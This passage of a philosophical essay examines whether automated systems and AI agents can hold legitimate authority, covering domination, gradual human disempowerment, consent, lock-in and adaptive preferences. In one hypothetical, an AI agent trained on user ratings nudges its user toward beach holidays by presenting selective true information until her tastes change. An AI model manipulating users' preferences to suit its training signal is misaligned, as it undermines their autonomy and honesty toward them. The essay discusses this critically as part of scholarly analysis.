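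Sparks and Jayaram concede that this may be a real loss of freedom and equality, but they are not sure how serious it is. A marriage would lack something essential if neither partner could resent the other, but, as they say, society is not much like a marriage. Being open to blame also doesn't prevent domination. For much of history, wives could resent their husbands but still had to obey them. The satisfied residents have little to resent at present, so their loss is that nobody would have to face them if that changed.

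### Machines that use judgement

Sparks and Jayaram add in a footnote that their argument would not hold for a very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will, a prospect they considered remote in 2022. Lazar thinks a machine can have power over people well before that point. His rough test in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) is that a system very likely has power over someone if it can affect her substantially, could have done otherwise, and is not under the effective control of another agent. The system need not be conscious or morally responsible.

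Lazar's clearest example is chatbots. When Anthropic trained its model Claude, one copy of the model ranked another copy's answers against a written list of principles. According to Lazar, the first list combined parts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with Apple's terms of service, without setting priorities among them. The model therefore did most of the interpreting itself. Users who run into the resulting limits are subject to Anthropic's power and, in Lazar's view, to the model's as well.

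This considerably weakens the case for automated rule, because automation was meant to remove discretion and here has moved it into the machine. If the town replaced its formula with a language model and told it to put each child where she would do best, parents would again depend on someone else's interpretation of a vague rule, this time that of a program nobody could shame or dismiss for cause.

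Whether we should call this domination depends on whether a program can intend anything. Lazar does not need to settle that question, because he does not rely on the republican idea of freedom. He thinks that nobody could eliminate every possibility of interference and that it would be undesirable to try. He also thinks that "domination" combines three complaints that are clearer when separate: the risk of wrongful interference, unequal standing, and a community's loss of control over its shared life. To address them, power must be used for good ends, through proper procedures, and by those with a right to it. Companies that "align" their models with human values meet at most the first of these requirements.

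Lazar imagines an online city, Pre-Emptopolis, to show what good ends leave out. People spend most of their time there, and forbidden actions are impossible. Nobody can steal or assault anyone, and messages that break the designers' norms never arrive. The city needs no police and no duty to obey, because nobody can disobey. We would still want to know what entitled the designers to choose the norms. Lazar doubts that anyone could build such a city, because no software is perfectly secure, but he uses it to identify something that ordinary law provides by accident.

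Rulers can enforce law efficiently only if most people obey it willingly, so they have to tell people what the law is. And because people can break the law, someone who thinks a law is unjust can break it in public and invite others to join her. Lazar compares these accidental virtues of law to a feature of insurance. The lucky subsidize the unlucky only because nobody knows in advance who will be lucky. If insurers could find out from genetic tests, the subsidy would disappear unless somebody deliberately restored it. Similarly, a ruler who can secure compliance through software no longer has to publish the rules or leave room for resistance, and will do so only if someone insists.

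### What keeps the system satisfactory

Suppose a town locks its decision-making software so that nobody can ever alter it. On Pettit's definition, nobody then dominates the residents, just as nobody dominates people who live in a harsh climate. But nobody can repair the software either. Anyone able to repair it would have some power over the residents, so a town that wants repairs can only decide who holds that power and who controls those people.

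A locked system would do no harm if it stayed good, but assuming that everyone is satisfied does not explain why they are or what would keep them so. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that large institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. People steer these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the institutions run on their work. Wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people.

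Governments have depended on people in much the same way. They have needed taxpayers, soldiers and a public that mostly complies without force, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need partly explains mass education and wider political rights. They cite rentier states as evidence of what happens without it. These states live on revenues such as oil, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI systems did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from their profits and police the country with machines, so it would lose little by ignoring its citizens. This could happen without the government intending it at the start, because competition with other countries would push it to automate, and companies that had grown rich from AI could press for policies that favoured more of it.

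The rentier states make the mechanism believable but do not show that it is inevitable. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one.

Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, looks much like the town on a national scale. Crime and petty corruption fall and public services improve. People still vote, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and even what the law is. Protest stops working because the state can predict and prevent it. Life could be comfortable for a long time. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, people can no longer get even basic necessities.

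Sparks and Jayaram treat an official's discretion as a danger to the citizen, whereas Kulveit and colleagues treat it as a protection, since soldiers can refuse an order and officials can apply a rigid law with some judgement. Discretion can be either, depending on who is in charge. Removing it protects people from a bad official under a decent government, but under a bad government it also takes away the protection of decent officials who might obstruct it.

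Critics doubt that people would let disempowerment go so far. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by complaining that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues for AI gods. This is a fair objection to the scenario of absolute disempowerment. It is weaker against relative disempowerment, because a politician in a contented town would have no such complaint to campaign on.

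It is also uncertain how much power voting would still give people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which people keep their votes and formal authority while real power moves to automated processes that do not depend on them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and calls it delusional to expect democracies to restrain AI and the companies behind it, since democracies do not hold private economic power to account even now. If that is true, it would also count against the view of Kulveit and colleagues that institutions have served people fairly well so far.

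Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario contains only feedback that makes matters worse. Nobody in it organizes against the change, although people have often influenced which technologies their societies adopted and how. He expects serious conflict over AI, possibly before the most powerful systems arrive, because people react to what they think a technology means as well as to what it does. The town's residents have no bad results to react to. Some might still come to resent being managed, but a movement against a system that everybody likes would struggle to recruit.

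Another reply is that handing decisions over might be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. Aligned AI, which reliably does what people want, could manage difficult problems better and so increase people's effective control. The post also asks why people could not deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, and guesses that these problems are about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

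In the discussion *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a participant who co-wrote the original paper doubted that loyal AI would be enough. If several small states in an arms race each had a loyal AI diplomat, the diplomats might still fail to negotiate an end to it. The participant was unsure, and thought it depended on whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. Dealing with problems as they emerge also requires someone who notices them and can still act.

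### Correcting the town's system

Suppose the town's published rule gives school places to siblings first and then to whoever lives nearest. Over ten years, routine updates change the weighting until children from the eastern estates almost never get into the school with the best laboratories, even when they live next door to it. Each parent knows only where her own child was placed, and the other schools are pleasant, so 10,000 residents still say in a poll that they are satisfied.

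| What the residents have | What happens to the change |
|---|---|
| No means of correction | It continues, and probably nobody finds out |
| A right to contest single decisions | An unhappy parent may win a different place for her child, but contented parents do not appeal |
| The same, with an independent audit | The auditor compares the places with the published rule and reports the difference, which the operator can ignore |
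| The same, with a power to replace the system or its operator | The residents can act on the report, if they have something to replace the system with |

An audit matters more here than in an unhappy town, because an auditor does not have to wait for a complaint. On Carter's probability view, each addition probably makes the residents a little freer. On the republican view, the power to replace the system makes the biggest difference, because the operator does not have to answer to the residents until they have it.

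Human auditors and appeal judges bring some discretion back. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for appeals because they think it still matters that the first decision did not depend on anyone's will. They add that a second program could hear the appeals. In the town, that would be a poor safeguard if the same updates had changed both programs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies a similar standard to whole societies. Extensive delegation may reduce people's influence if they become more dependent and lose practical options for contesting or replacing the systems they use. A legal right to switch suppliers may not give them a practical option. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so a fault in one company's service could affect many customers at once.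 If every allocation system on the market ran on the same model, the town could still have the same fault after switching suppliers.

The town would also need people who still knew how to allocate school places. It could pay two clerks to do one school's list by hand every spring, though their list would probably be slightly worse than the machine's. Without people who had this skill, the residents could vote to switch the system off and then find that nobody could do its work.

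## Whether consent or better judgment gives a machine the right to decide

A supporter of the town's system could say that the residents need no power over it because it has a right to allocate their school places. It might have this right because it judges better than they do, or because they agreed to let it decide. Either ground can exist without the other, though people often confuse them. A burglar who invests brilliantly still has no right to move Ana's savings, but she can give that right to a friend who is bad with money.

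### Wolff's case against obeying anyone

The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, in *In Defense of Anarchism*, argues that people who obey an authority are not autonomous, even if they consented to it or it has better judgment. He defines authority as the right to command and to be obeyed, and obeying as doing what someone tells you *because* he tells you. A robber with a gun has power over you but no authority. If a ship is sinking and everyone is following the captain's orders, you may decide to follow them too, because confusion would lead to deaths. But you would do the same if a passenger had started giving the orders, so you are not obeying the captain in Wolff's sense.

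Wolff concludes that because people can choose and can reason about their choices, they are responsible for what they do and have a duty to work out for themselves what they ought to do. They can learn from others as a mathematician learns by following someone else's proof, but they should not take another person's word about their duties as they might take an explorer's word about places they cannot see. If Ana reads her agent's comparison of the five savings plans and follows the reasoning, she is still deciding for herself. If she accepts the pick because it came from the agent, she forfeits her autonomy on that question but remains responsible for what she does.

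But Wolff also admits that forfeiting autonomy can be reasonable. He follows whatever treatment his doctor prescribes, and he wonders whether it is ever reasonable to do otherwise in a world so full of technical expertise. If he can defer about medicine, it is hard to see why Ana cannot defer about savings. His standard is demanding, since he thinks American citizens are obliged to learn enough science to reach their own view on nuclear policy. Someone who tried to do the same for pensions, medicine and schools would have time for little else. We need a way to judge when deferring is acceptable, and Wolff's argument does not provide one.

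### When better judgment is enough for Raz

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks whether anyone can be justified in subjecting her will to another's. He had already given his answer, the "service conception", which holds that authorities are legitimate only if they serve the people under them. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) and *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (Mark McBride, 2011) both set out its four parts.

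Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. Ana's agent should pick a plan because of her age and income, not because its maker earns a commission. Under the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably follow the reasons that apply to you better by accepting his directives than by working things out yourself.

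Under the pre-emption thesis, the directive replaces some of your reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. Simple arithmetic makes this more plausible, even though it sounds like blind obedience. Suppose that out of 100 choices between two plans, the agent would pick the better one 95 times and Ana 80 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They would disagree about 23 of the choices, and the agent would be right about 19 of those. If Ana overrode it every time they disagreed, she would be back to 80 good choices, so to get all 95 she has to stop weighing her own opinion against the agent's.

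Quigley objects that people would probably do better with an automatic habit of obeying that they can still break. Quigley is writing about obedience to the state, but the point also applies to Ana. She would beat 95 if she could spot even one of the 4 choices that the agent gets wrong and she gets right, and otherwise left it alone. If the agent never made a mistake, she would have nothing to spot, but she can't be certain of that, so she has a reason to keep the ability to break the habit.

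The last part is the independence condition. An authority has a claim on you only in matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for yourself. Suppose Ana's agent, which already picks her savings plan and her doctor, now offers to choose a husband for her.

| Decision | Reasons that should guide it | Would Ana do better by following the agent? | Is getting it right more important than deciding for herself? |
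|---|---|---|---|
| Savings plan | Her age, income and tolerance for risk | Yes, by supposition | Usually |
| Doctor | Her illnesses, the doctors' results, whom she finds easy to talk to | Yes, by supposition | Mostly, though she may want a say in who examines her |
| Partner | Whatever would make a marriage good for her | Yes, by supposition | Probably not |

Because we assume the machine decides well, it satisfies the dependence and normal justification theses in every row of the table. Pre-emption follows wherever it has authority. Only the independence condition can distinguish letting the machine choose a savings plan from letting it choose a husband, so whether it has authority in each case depends almost entirely on that condition.

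Kirby explains that Raz included the condition because people partly create what is valuable in their own lives by taking on projects, commitments and relationships. If Ana marries Tom, she will have reasons to look after his sick mother that she would not have if she married Sam. Some of her reasons for staying with Tom will exist only because she chose him. The agent may be able to predict that she would be content with either man, but it cannot base its decision on reasons that her choice has yet to create.

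Many people have been happy in marriages that their parents arranged, so not everyone will agree that choosing is more important here, and the theory doesn't say how to settle the disagreement. The legal scholar Hugo Cyr distinguishes issues where we want the right answer from those where we want the answer to be ours. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr suggests that people assign issues to these groups, and that no issue belongs to either by nature. If Ana refuses on principle to own shares in arms makers, and cares about working out where she draws the line, her savings, like her marriage, may be an issue where she wants the answer to be hers.

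Raz thought this account answered Wolff. He argued that a person who follows an authority still relies on herself, because she uses her own judgment to decide whom to follow. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, thinks that even if the account is right, it only trades one aspect of autonomy for another. That seems a fair description of Ana, who uses her judgment to choose the agent and then stops using it on savings plans.

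The answer to Wolff also assumes that people can tell who deserves to be followed. In 2006 Raz wrote that subjects must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they would follow the right one only by luck. But he also held that a government can have authority over citizens who sincerely and persistently deny that it does. Kirby argues that Raz cannot hold both views. If subjects must be able to form a reliable belief that the authority is legitimate, they keep their self-reliance, but the government loses its authority over those who could never be convinced. Dropping that requirement preserves the government's authority over those citizens, but then they are not relying on their own judgment when they obey.

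Ana can compare ten years of the agent's picks with what a cheap index fund would have earned her. The town's residents know only that they like their schools, which doesn't show that the system allocates places better than they would have. If Raz's 2006 position is right, a system the council installed overnight without telling anyone has no authority, however good its decisions are.

### Why knowing best may not make anyone the boss

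Raz's critics deny that better judgment gives anyone a right to command. The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma rejects Raz's normal justification thesis both as a reason for an individual to accept someone's authority and as a test of a state's legitimacy.

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall has a counterexample that closely resembles Ana's case. Suppose you have good reasons to save for retirement, you don't owe it to anyone else to do so, and you would save best by following a financial expert's instructions. By the normal justification thesis, the expert seems to have authority over you. But ignoring her would only be foolish, not disobedient, because she has no standing to demand anything from you. Darwall thinks nobody can have authority without the standing to hold people accountable.

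Raz agreed that the expert has no authority, but denied that his thesis gives her any. As McBride reconstructs his reply, once she has told you which fund is best and you believe her, you know what she knows, so treating her advice as an order would not help you further. To give her authority, expertise has to come with something else, such as a need for people to coordinate or for someone to settle a vague boundary.

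On this reply, the town's system has a better claim to authority than Ana's agent. The agent is an expert, and it may move her money only because she told it to. The town's system settles something parents can't work out from the facts alone, because nobody has the last place at a popular school until somebody allocates it. The town needs to coordinate, as drivers do when they need a rule about which side of the road to use. But this shows only that the town must have one allocation. A panel of clerks or a lottery could also provide one, so the need to coordinate does not explain why this system should be in charge.

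The political philosopher David Estlund thinks that expertise does not explain a right to rule either. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), he calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that people have a right to rule because they know what should be done. He compares it to religion. If one religion is true and those who know the truth should rule, then its followers should rule over everyone else, including people who can see no reason to think that they know it. He says that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every *qualified* point of view. Qualified views exclude crazy and vicious ones, such as a belief that one's own race should rule the others, but include many that are merely mistaken.

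Estlund thinks the quality of decisions matters too. If fairness were all that mattered, we could replace elections with coin flips, which also give everyone an equal chance of influencing the result. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, but only because trials have some tendency to get things right. A more accurate method might exist, but it could not legitimately replace the jury unless it were acceptable to every qualified point of view.

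Estlund used this argument in Cato Unbound (2006) against the economist Bryan Caplan, who wanted economists to have more power over policy. Caplan gave a good answer there in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006). He wrote that "because I know best", if true, is a much more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the appeal to general acceptability came close to assuming that democracy is right. Estlund at least owes an explanation of why a mistaken person's objection should count against a ruler who is right.

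Estlund's objection still applies to a contented town where nobody doubts the system. In his exchange with Caplan, he said it was enough that some reasonable citizens *could* have doubts. He would therefore ask what the residents could reasonably object to if they saw the rule.

Peter (2019), in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, is more favourable to experts. She agrees that expertise is not enough for authority, but thinks it can be one of the grounds. A flight attendant who panics and shouts random instructions is not a legitimate authority even if the instructions happen to empty the plane, because he doesn't know what he is doing. She adds that politics usually needs mutual accountability because its questions are complex and people have good reason to dispute who the experts are. This reason is weakest in a town where nobody disputes anything, but it is stronger if we ask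 about the rule instead of the results, since there are no obvious experts on whether siblings should come before near neighbours.

### When nobody can understand the decision

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* extends Estlund's argument from experts to software. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms organize the information behind decisions and limit how people can take part in making them, though officials may still sign the decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must be open to participation and understandable to the people they affect, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Such systems therefore threaten the legitimacy of government even when their results are excellent.

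One reply is that it should be enough for citizens to know roughly what a program does, such as picking out probable tax evaders, without knowing which facts about them it uses. Danaher disagrees, because people whom the state coerces should be able to examine those facts and argue about them. He doubts that designers can easily make this possible, because companies and governments keep algorithms secret, programs that learn from data often cannot show why they gave a particular answer, and each new program runs on top of many others.

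Any parent can use a map to check a school placement rule such as "siblings first, then whoever lives nearest". A program that has learned from thousands of school records where each child will do best is much harder to check, and this is a serious problem. A parent could be delighted with the program's choice and still have no idea what she would need to dispute if she were unhappy with it.

Danaher is less opposed to algocracy than his argument suggests. He thinks algorithms can find tax evaders whom understaffed agencies would miss, and might treat minorities more fairly than officials do. He therefore wants to weigh the loss of understanding against these benefits. If understanding is only one consideration among several, the contented town's benefits may outweigh the loss. But if legitimate government requires understanding, good results cannot make up for its absence. Chomanski (2022),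 in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, identifies this requirement as a separate premise of Danaher's argument, and argues that governments nevertheless seem to have good reasons to rely on algorithms.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) raises a different objection, arguing that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because opaque government violates duties and rights, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties in the relevant sense. A program that cannot give its reasons is not hiding anything from citizens, so it does not wrong them as a minister would by hiding hers. But the council that chose the program does have a duty to explain itself. If it cannot explain how the program decides, it has at least made that duty impossible to carry out.

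### What consent requires

Estlund notes that a doctor's right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent and only secondarily from her expertise. If the same is true of machines, the debate about better judgment matters less, because the agent gets its right to decide from Ana's permission. Its good judgment is a reason for her to give that permission.

Consent gives a machine the right to decide for a person only under certain conditions. She must know what she is agreeing to, since nobody can consent without realizing it. She must also agree voluntarily. If someone threatens to kill you unless you lend him your car, your "OK" gives him no right to it. She needs a real alternative too, as David Hume argued in 1748. He compared citizens to a man who is carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. The man's staying on board does not show that he accepts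 the captain's rule. Finally, if the arrangement lasts for years, she should be able to withdraw.

Ana's arrangement meets all four conditions for now. The town's fails the first if the council installed the system overnight, so whether consent was voluntary doesn't arise. A resident's only alternative is to move away, which might mean giving up her job and taking her children away from their friends. If she stays and changes her mind, it has no effect.

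The council could do better by publishing the rule, offering to keep the old clerks instead, and holding a vote. But even if every adult votes yes, the vote binds only those who took part. If one adult in twenty-five dies or moves away each year and a newcomer or new adult replaces them, then after seventeen years about half the adults will never have voted on the system. The town would have to keep asking for consent to have everyone's.

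On Wolff's view, consent can give a machine the right to decide, but even perfect consent does not by itself keep the person who gives it autonomous. He accepts that someone who promises to obey may be obliged to do so. But if the promise is her only reason for obeying, she is no longer the author of the laws she follows and has become the willing subject of another person.

### Selling oneself into slavery

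The most extreme case is consent to an arrangement that nobody can leave. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that adults should generally be free to harm themselves, but he thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. The principle of freedom, he wrote, "cannot require that he should be free not to be free". Mill reasoned that we leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, and that a man who sells himself defeats this purpose because he gives up all future use of his liberty in one act.

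His argument is about enforcement. A man may still do as another tells him every day of his life, provided that he can stop.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick disagreed, and thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery. If a man's life is his own, it is hard to say why he should not be free to sell it. He may also have an excellent reason, such as paying for an operation that will save his daughter. Refusing him the contract to protect his future liberty looks like the paternalism that Mill rejected everywhere else.

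The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested a more practical defence. Courts cannot reliably tell which would-be slaves have chosen freely, and mistakes would be terrible, so it is safer to enforce none of these contracts. This avoids the paternalism, but it depends on courts being fallible. If a machine could tell with certainty that a choice was voluntary, only Mill's reason would remain.

Mill's argument is also hard to apply to anything less than slavery. People who buy an annuity permanently give up their savings in return for an income for life, and nobody thinks they have enslaved themselves. If Ana permanently handed her savings to the agent, she would be in much the same position, with plenty of liberty left. If she then did the same with her medical care, her job, her home and her friendships, she would have little left. No single step would look like slavery, and Mill does not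 say at which step the law should stop her.

### Losing the way out

Ana could also lose her ability to withdraw even if she never signed anything irrevocable. Danaher describes warehouses that used what Amazon called chaotic storage. An algorithm put each item wherever there was free shelf space, so very different products ended up side by side. This reduced waste, but workers needed the algorithm to plot a route to the items in an order. The managers could have switched it off at any time, but workers would then have been unable to find the items.

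*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls vulnerability "pathogenic" when an attempt to help creates it or makes it worse. Its examples are chatbots that comfort lonely people but can deepen their dependence. It also warns that a person's decisions can pass to such a system without her noticing.

Suppose that Ana loses the skill of comparing plans, as Green feared. Taking her savings back would have required an afternoon of reading at the start, but after fifteen years with the agent it would require months of study. The delegation is then no longer revocable in practice, even though nobody has changed its terms.

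Ana's consent may still hold even though she cannot withdraw it. A surgeon may continue operating on a patient who is under anaesthetic and cannot withdraw hers. But the operation is short, and the surgeon told the patient beforehand what she was agreeing to. Ana's use of the agent has no planned end, and she probably did not know that using it would make it harder to stop. If the company had warned her and she had accepted the risk, she would have less reason to complain.

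Most people cannot grow their own food or set a broken leg, but they don't seem unfree, since they can go to another shop or doctor. By the same reasoning, Ana doesn't need to be able to manage her own savings if she can change agents. She does need to know enough to recognize a bad agent, but that is a smaller skill and easier to keep.

Lost skill also raises a problem for the normal justification thesis, because a machine could strengthen its claim to authority by making people worse at deciding. In the earlier example, the agent made 95 good choices out of 100 and Ana made 80. If years of dependence bring her down to 60, the agent's lead grows from 15 to 35 although it has not improved. Raz could answer that Ana's reasons include a reason to stay capable. An agent that served all her reasons would sometimes make her compare the plans herself, even if she did it slightly worse. It would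 then have to judge its success by more than the quality of her savings plan or how pleased she was.

### What unanimity adds

In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed with Caplan that a majority bosses people just as a panel of experts would. Unanimity seems to remove this common objection to government, since no majority is imposing its will on anyone. But "everyone agrees" can mean that people actually said yes, that they would say yes, or that nobody has complained.

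Wolff accepts only actual agreement. He thinks that authority and autonomy are compatible in a unanimous direct democracy, where everyone votes on every law and a single vote against defeats it. Its members might unanimously adopt principles for arbitrating disputes. A member who later loses a case is still bound by the decision, because he helped to make the principles. A program could replace the arbitrators, for example by assigning school places under the rule "siblings first, then whoever lives nearest". So even an anarchist could accept the program's authority over school places, if every resident had voted for its rule.

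That condition is very hard to meet in a town of 10,000. If each resident had a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, independently of the rest, the chance that nobody objected would be about one in 22,000. When an official reports that all 10,000 have agreed, it is more likely that some of them had no opportunity to refuse.

Hypothetical agreement is easier to get than actual agreement, but it mostly restates the case for the arrangement. Estlund's version does more. He noticed that in theories of consent, threats can invalidate an agreement but nothing can invalidate a refusal, and he proposed that a refusal has no force when it would be wrong to refuse. If a flight attendant needs your help with injured passengers after a crash, you are under her authority even if you refuse it. But if a town has another fair way to allocate places, a parent does nothing wrong by preferring it, so her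 refusal to let the town's system place her daughter counts.

The town has only the absence of complaint, which is the weakest of the three. John Locke thought people consent to a government merely by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that people could then consent without knowing it, so whether they were under an authority would not be up to them. Wolff says that when others make laws for us, "it does not matter that I am pleased with the outcome after the fact".

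One resident, a grandmother raising two boys, might decide that she no longer wants software to allocate school places. If the residents had adopted the system under Wolff's unanimity rule, it would lose its authority until they found something everyone could accept, which would greatly inconvenience the other 9,999. In the town as it is, the software would still allocate the boys' places despite her objection.

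## Whether people's satisfaction is their own

The town's residents have never complained about their school places, but that would mean less if the system had also influenced what they want. A machine can satisfy people by changing their preferences to fit its decisions, as well as by meeting the preferences they already have.

### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, who named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the story, pointed out that if satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes, since he no longer wants any. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that a person forms because of what is available, so satisfying it proves little. Elster distinguished this from a deliberate change of taste. Someone who is losing her hearing and sets out to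 love painting instead of music knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox's taste changes without his noticing.

The same thing could happen in the town if routine updates kept children from the eastern estates out of the school with the best laboratories. Parents on the estates might come to say the school is too competitive and they would never send a child there. They would be sincere and satisfied, but the updates that excluded their children would also have produced their satisfaction.

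The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about much poorer people. Sen argued that people who have had very little for a long time often adjust their hopes to what seems possible. He cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the worst-off people there. Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. Because they knew no other way of living, they showed no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to think about it. Both concluded that governments should look at what people are able to do as well as how content they are.

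People with decent jobs adapt their preferences too. In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham imagine an employee whose boss values her work so much that he keeps promoting other people to management. She comes to think that management would mean long hours and unfamiliar colleagues, and that she doesn't want it anyway.

Some readers of the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese Daoism, have thought that freedom consists in contentment. *The Happy Slave Isn't Free* traces this interpretation back to the commentator Guo Xiang, who died in 312, and rejects it because it cannot deal with happy slaves or with sour grapes, where people stop wanting what they cannot get. Guo's side has a point, since people who stop wanting something out of reach are better off than those who keep longing for it. But their contentment does not excuse anyone who could help them get it and refuses.

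### Whether doubting people is an insult

Telling the parents on the eastern estates that they don't really like their schools would be insulting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when outside pressure limits someone's independence but she can still reflect on her options and choose, overriding her for her own good shows her less respect than letting her make her own mistakes. The entry allows that intervening may sometimes be right, but says that something is lost even then.

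Critics of technology can be disrespectful in the same way. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that it is disrespectful to treat people as unable to judge the systems they use. They agree with Danaher that we should not uncritically describe people as helpless, because people usually have some control over whether and how they use an AI assistant.

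If we discounted every taste that circumstances had shaped, we would have very few left to respect, and we would have to discount our own as well. A baker's daughter may like bread because there was always bread in the house. Rubel and colleagues report the philosopher Joel Feinberg's observation that nobody selects his own country, language or traditions.

But Sen and Nussbaum can doubt whether contentment is good evidence about a school system without taking decisions away from contented parents. The town could offer families on the eastern estates some places at the school with the laboratories, along with a visit and a free bus. Some parents would probably still prefer the school they have, and their preference would then be much better evidence that it suits them.

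An offer like this helps when people have adapted to a lack of options, but it helps less if they had the options all along and someone else changed what they wanted.

### Five years of beach holidays

When Ana first got her AI agent, she spent every summer walking between mountain huts. The huts take bookings only by telephone, which the agent handles badly, but it can book a beach resort in seconds. Its maker trained it to complete bookings that users rate highly. So it learned to mention the rain whenever she asked about mountains, list resorts first and send her photographs of the sea in February. Everything it told her was true. Five years later, Ana loves the beach and gives every holiday top marks. She hasn't noticed how much her tastes have changed. The huts are still open, and she could override the agent and go to one tomorrow.

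The agent taught Ana to like beaches, whereas Berlin's prisoner taught himself to like his cell. Whether her taste is her own depends on which theory of autonomy we accept.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin looked at what people think of their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish he didn't want it. On Frankfurt's theory, he does not smoke freely, because he doesn't want this desire to move him. A free person wholeheartedly wants to act on the desire she acts on. Frankfurt was writing about free will, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* point out, but other philosophers have used his theory as a model of autonomy. Ana passes Frankfurt's test, because she wants to go to the beach and is pleased that she wants to. Her approval is less than endorsement, because she doesn't know how she came to have the desire.

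But the agent may have produced this approval too, just as an upbringing can lead a woman to approve of her own submissiveness. Five years of photographs could have led Ana to admire people who relax by the sea. Experiments on "choice blindness", in which people defend choices they never made, suggest that people can also misjudge their own preferences. And the philosopher Sarah Buss has argued that a whim may express what someone cares about better than her considered opinion does. If Ana stops outside a shop to stare at the walking boots, that may be better evidence of what she cares about than her description of herself as a beach person.

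The meaning of "identify" is also unclear. If Ana only has to acknowledge that a desire is part of her, then an addict can identify with his addiction. If she has to approve of it, then nobody acts autonomously when acting on a trait they dislike, such as impatience. Partly in response to objections like these, Dworkin later dropped the requirement that people identify with their desires and asked only that they be *able* to question whether they do. Ana still meets this condition, though in five years nothing has prompted her to ask.

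On John Christman's account, as Rubel and colleagues explain it, an autonomous person is competent to form and act on her values, and would not feel alienated from them after sustained, undistorted critical reflection that includes how she came to have them. She would be alienated if she could not fit them into an acceptable story of her own life. Suppose Ana reads a log of everything the agent showed her and why. Christman would count the taste as her own if she shrugged and said that her parents got her into the mountains in much the same way, but not if she felt that the company had used her.

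One difficulty is that Ana herself is the judge, and if the agent has also made her more easygoing, she will mind its other effects on her less. A company could therefore pass the test by making its users so easygoing that they object to nothing. Christman rules out distorted reflection, but to apply that rule we would already have to know which of Ana's attitudes the agent had distorted, which is what we were supposed to learn from the test.

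Marina Oshana (1998), in *Personal Autonomy and Society*, argues that autonomy depends on people's relations with others as well as on their psychology. Dworkin had written that an autonomous person could be "a tyrant or a slave", provided that he identified with that life. Oshana disagrees, giving the example of a man who chose slavery and is happy with it. She argues that he isn't autonomous, because someone else controls how he lives. In her view, autonomous people have actual power over the important parts of their lives, and nobody else can take it away just by deciding to.

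Oshana and Christman disagree most clearly about a woman with a successful career and plenty of money who would rather defer to a controlling partner. Oshana considers her autonomous because she could change how she lives, while Christman does not, because her life doesn't fit her values. Rubel and colleagues see little need to choose between the two accounts, since under both, people lack autonomy in most cases of oppression, though for different reasons.

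This doesn't help much with Ana. She has money, an override and other ways to book a holiday, so by Oshana's standard she is probably autonomous, even if she would be furious to learn what the agent had done. A supporter of Oshana could answer that a company able to steer someone's tastes for five years already has considerable power over how she lives. But close friends have that kind of power too, so by this reasoning hardly anyone would be autonomous.

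The usual objection to Oshana is that she denies that a monk is autonomous if his order controls every part of his life, even if he joined because of his deepest values. That brings back the worry about reserving autonomy for lives that philosophers approve of. Oshana accepts that her account is in a sense "perfectionist", meaning that it takes a view on which conditions are good for people. She also accepts that other things can outweigh autonomy, so she could say that the monk was right to give his up. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, prefers to say that people can defer autonomously if they competently authorize the arrangement at its start, as it continues, or both. The timing matters a great deal in Ana's case. Five years ago she agreed to let the agent book her holidays, but nobody has since asked her whether she wants it to go on influencing what she likes.

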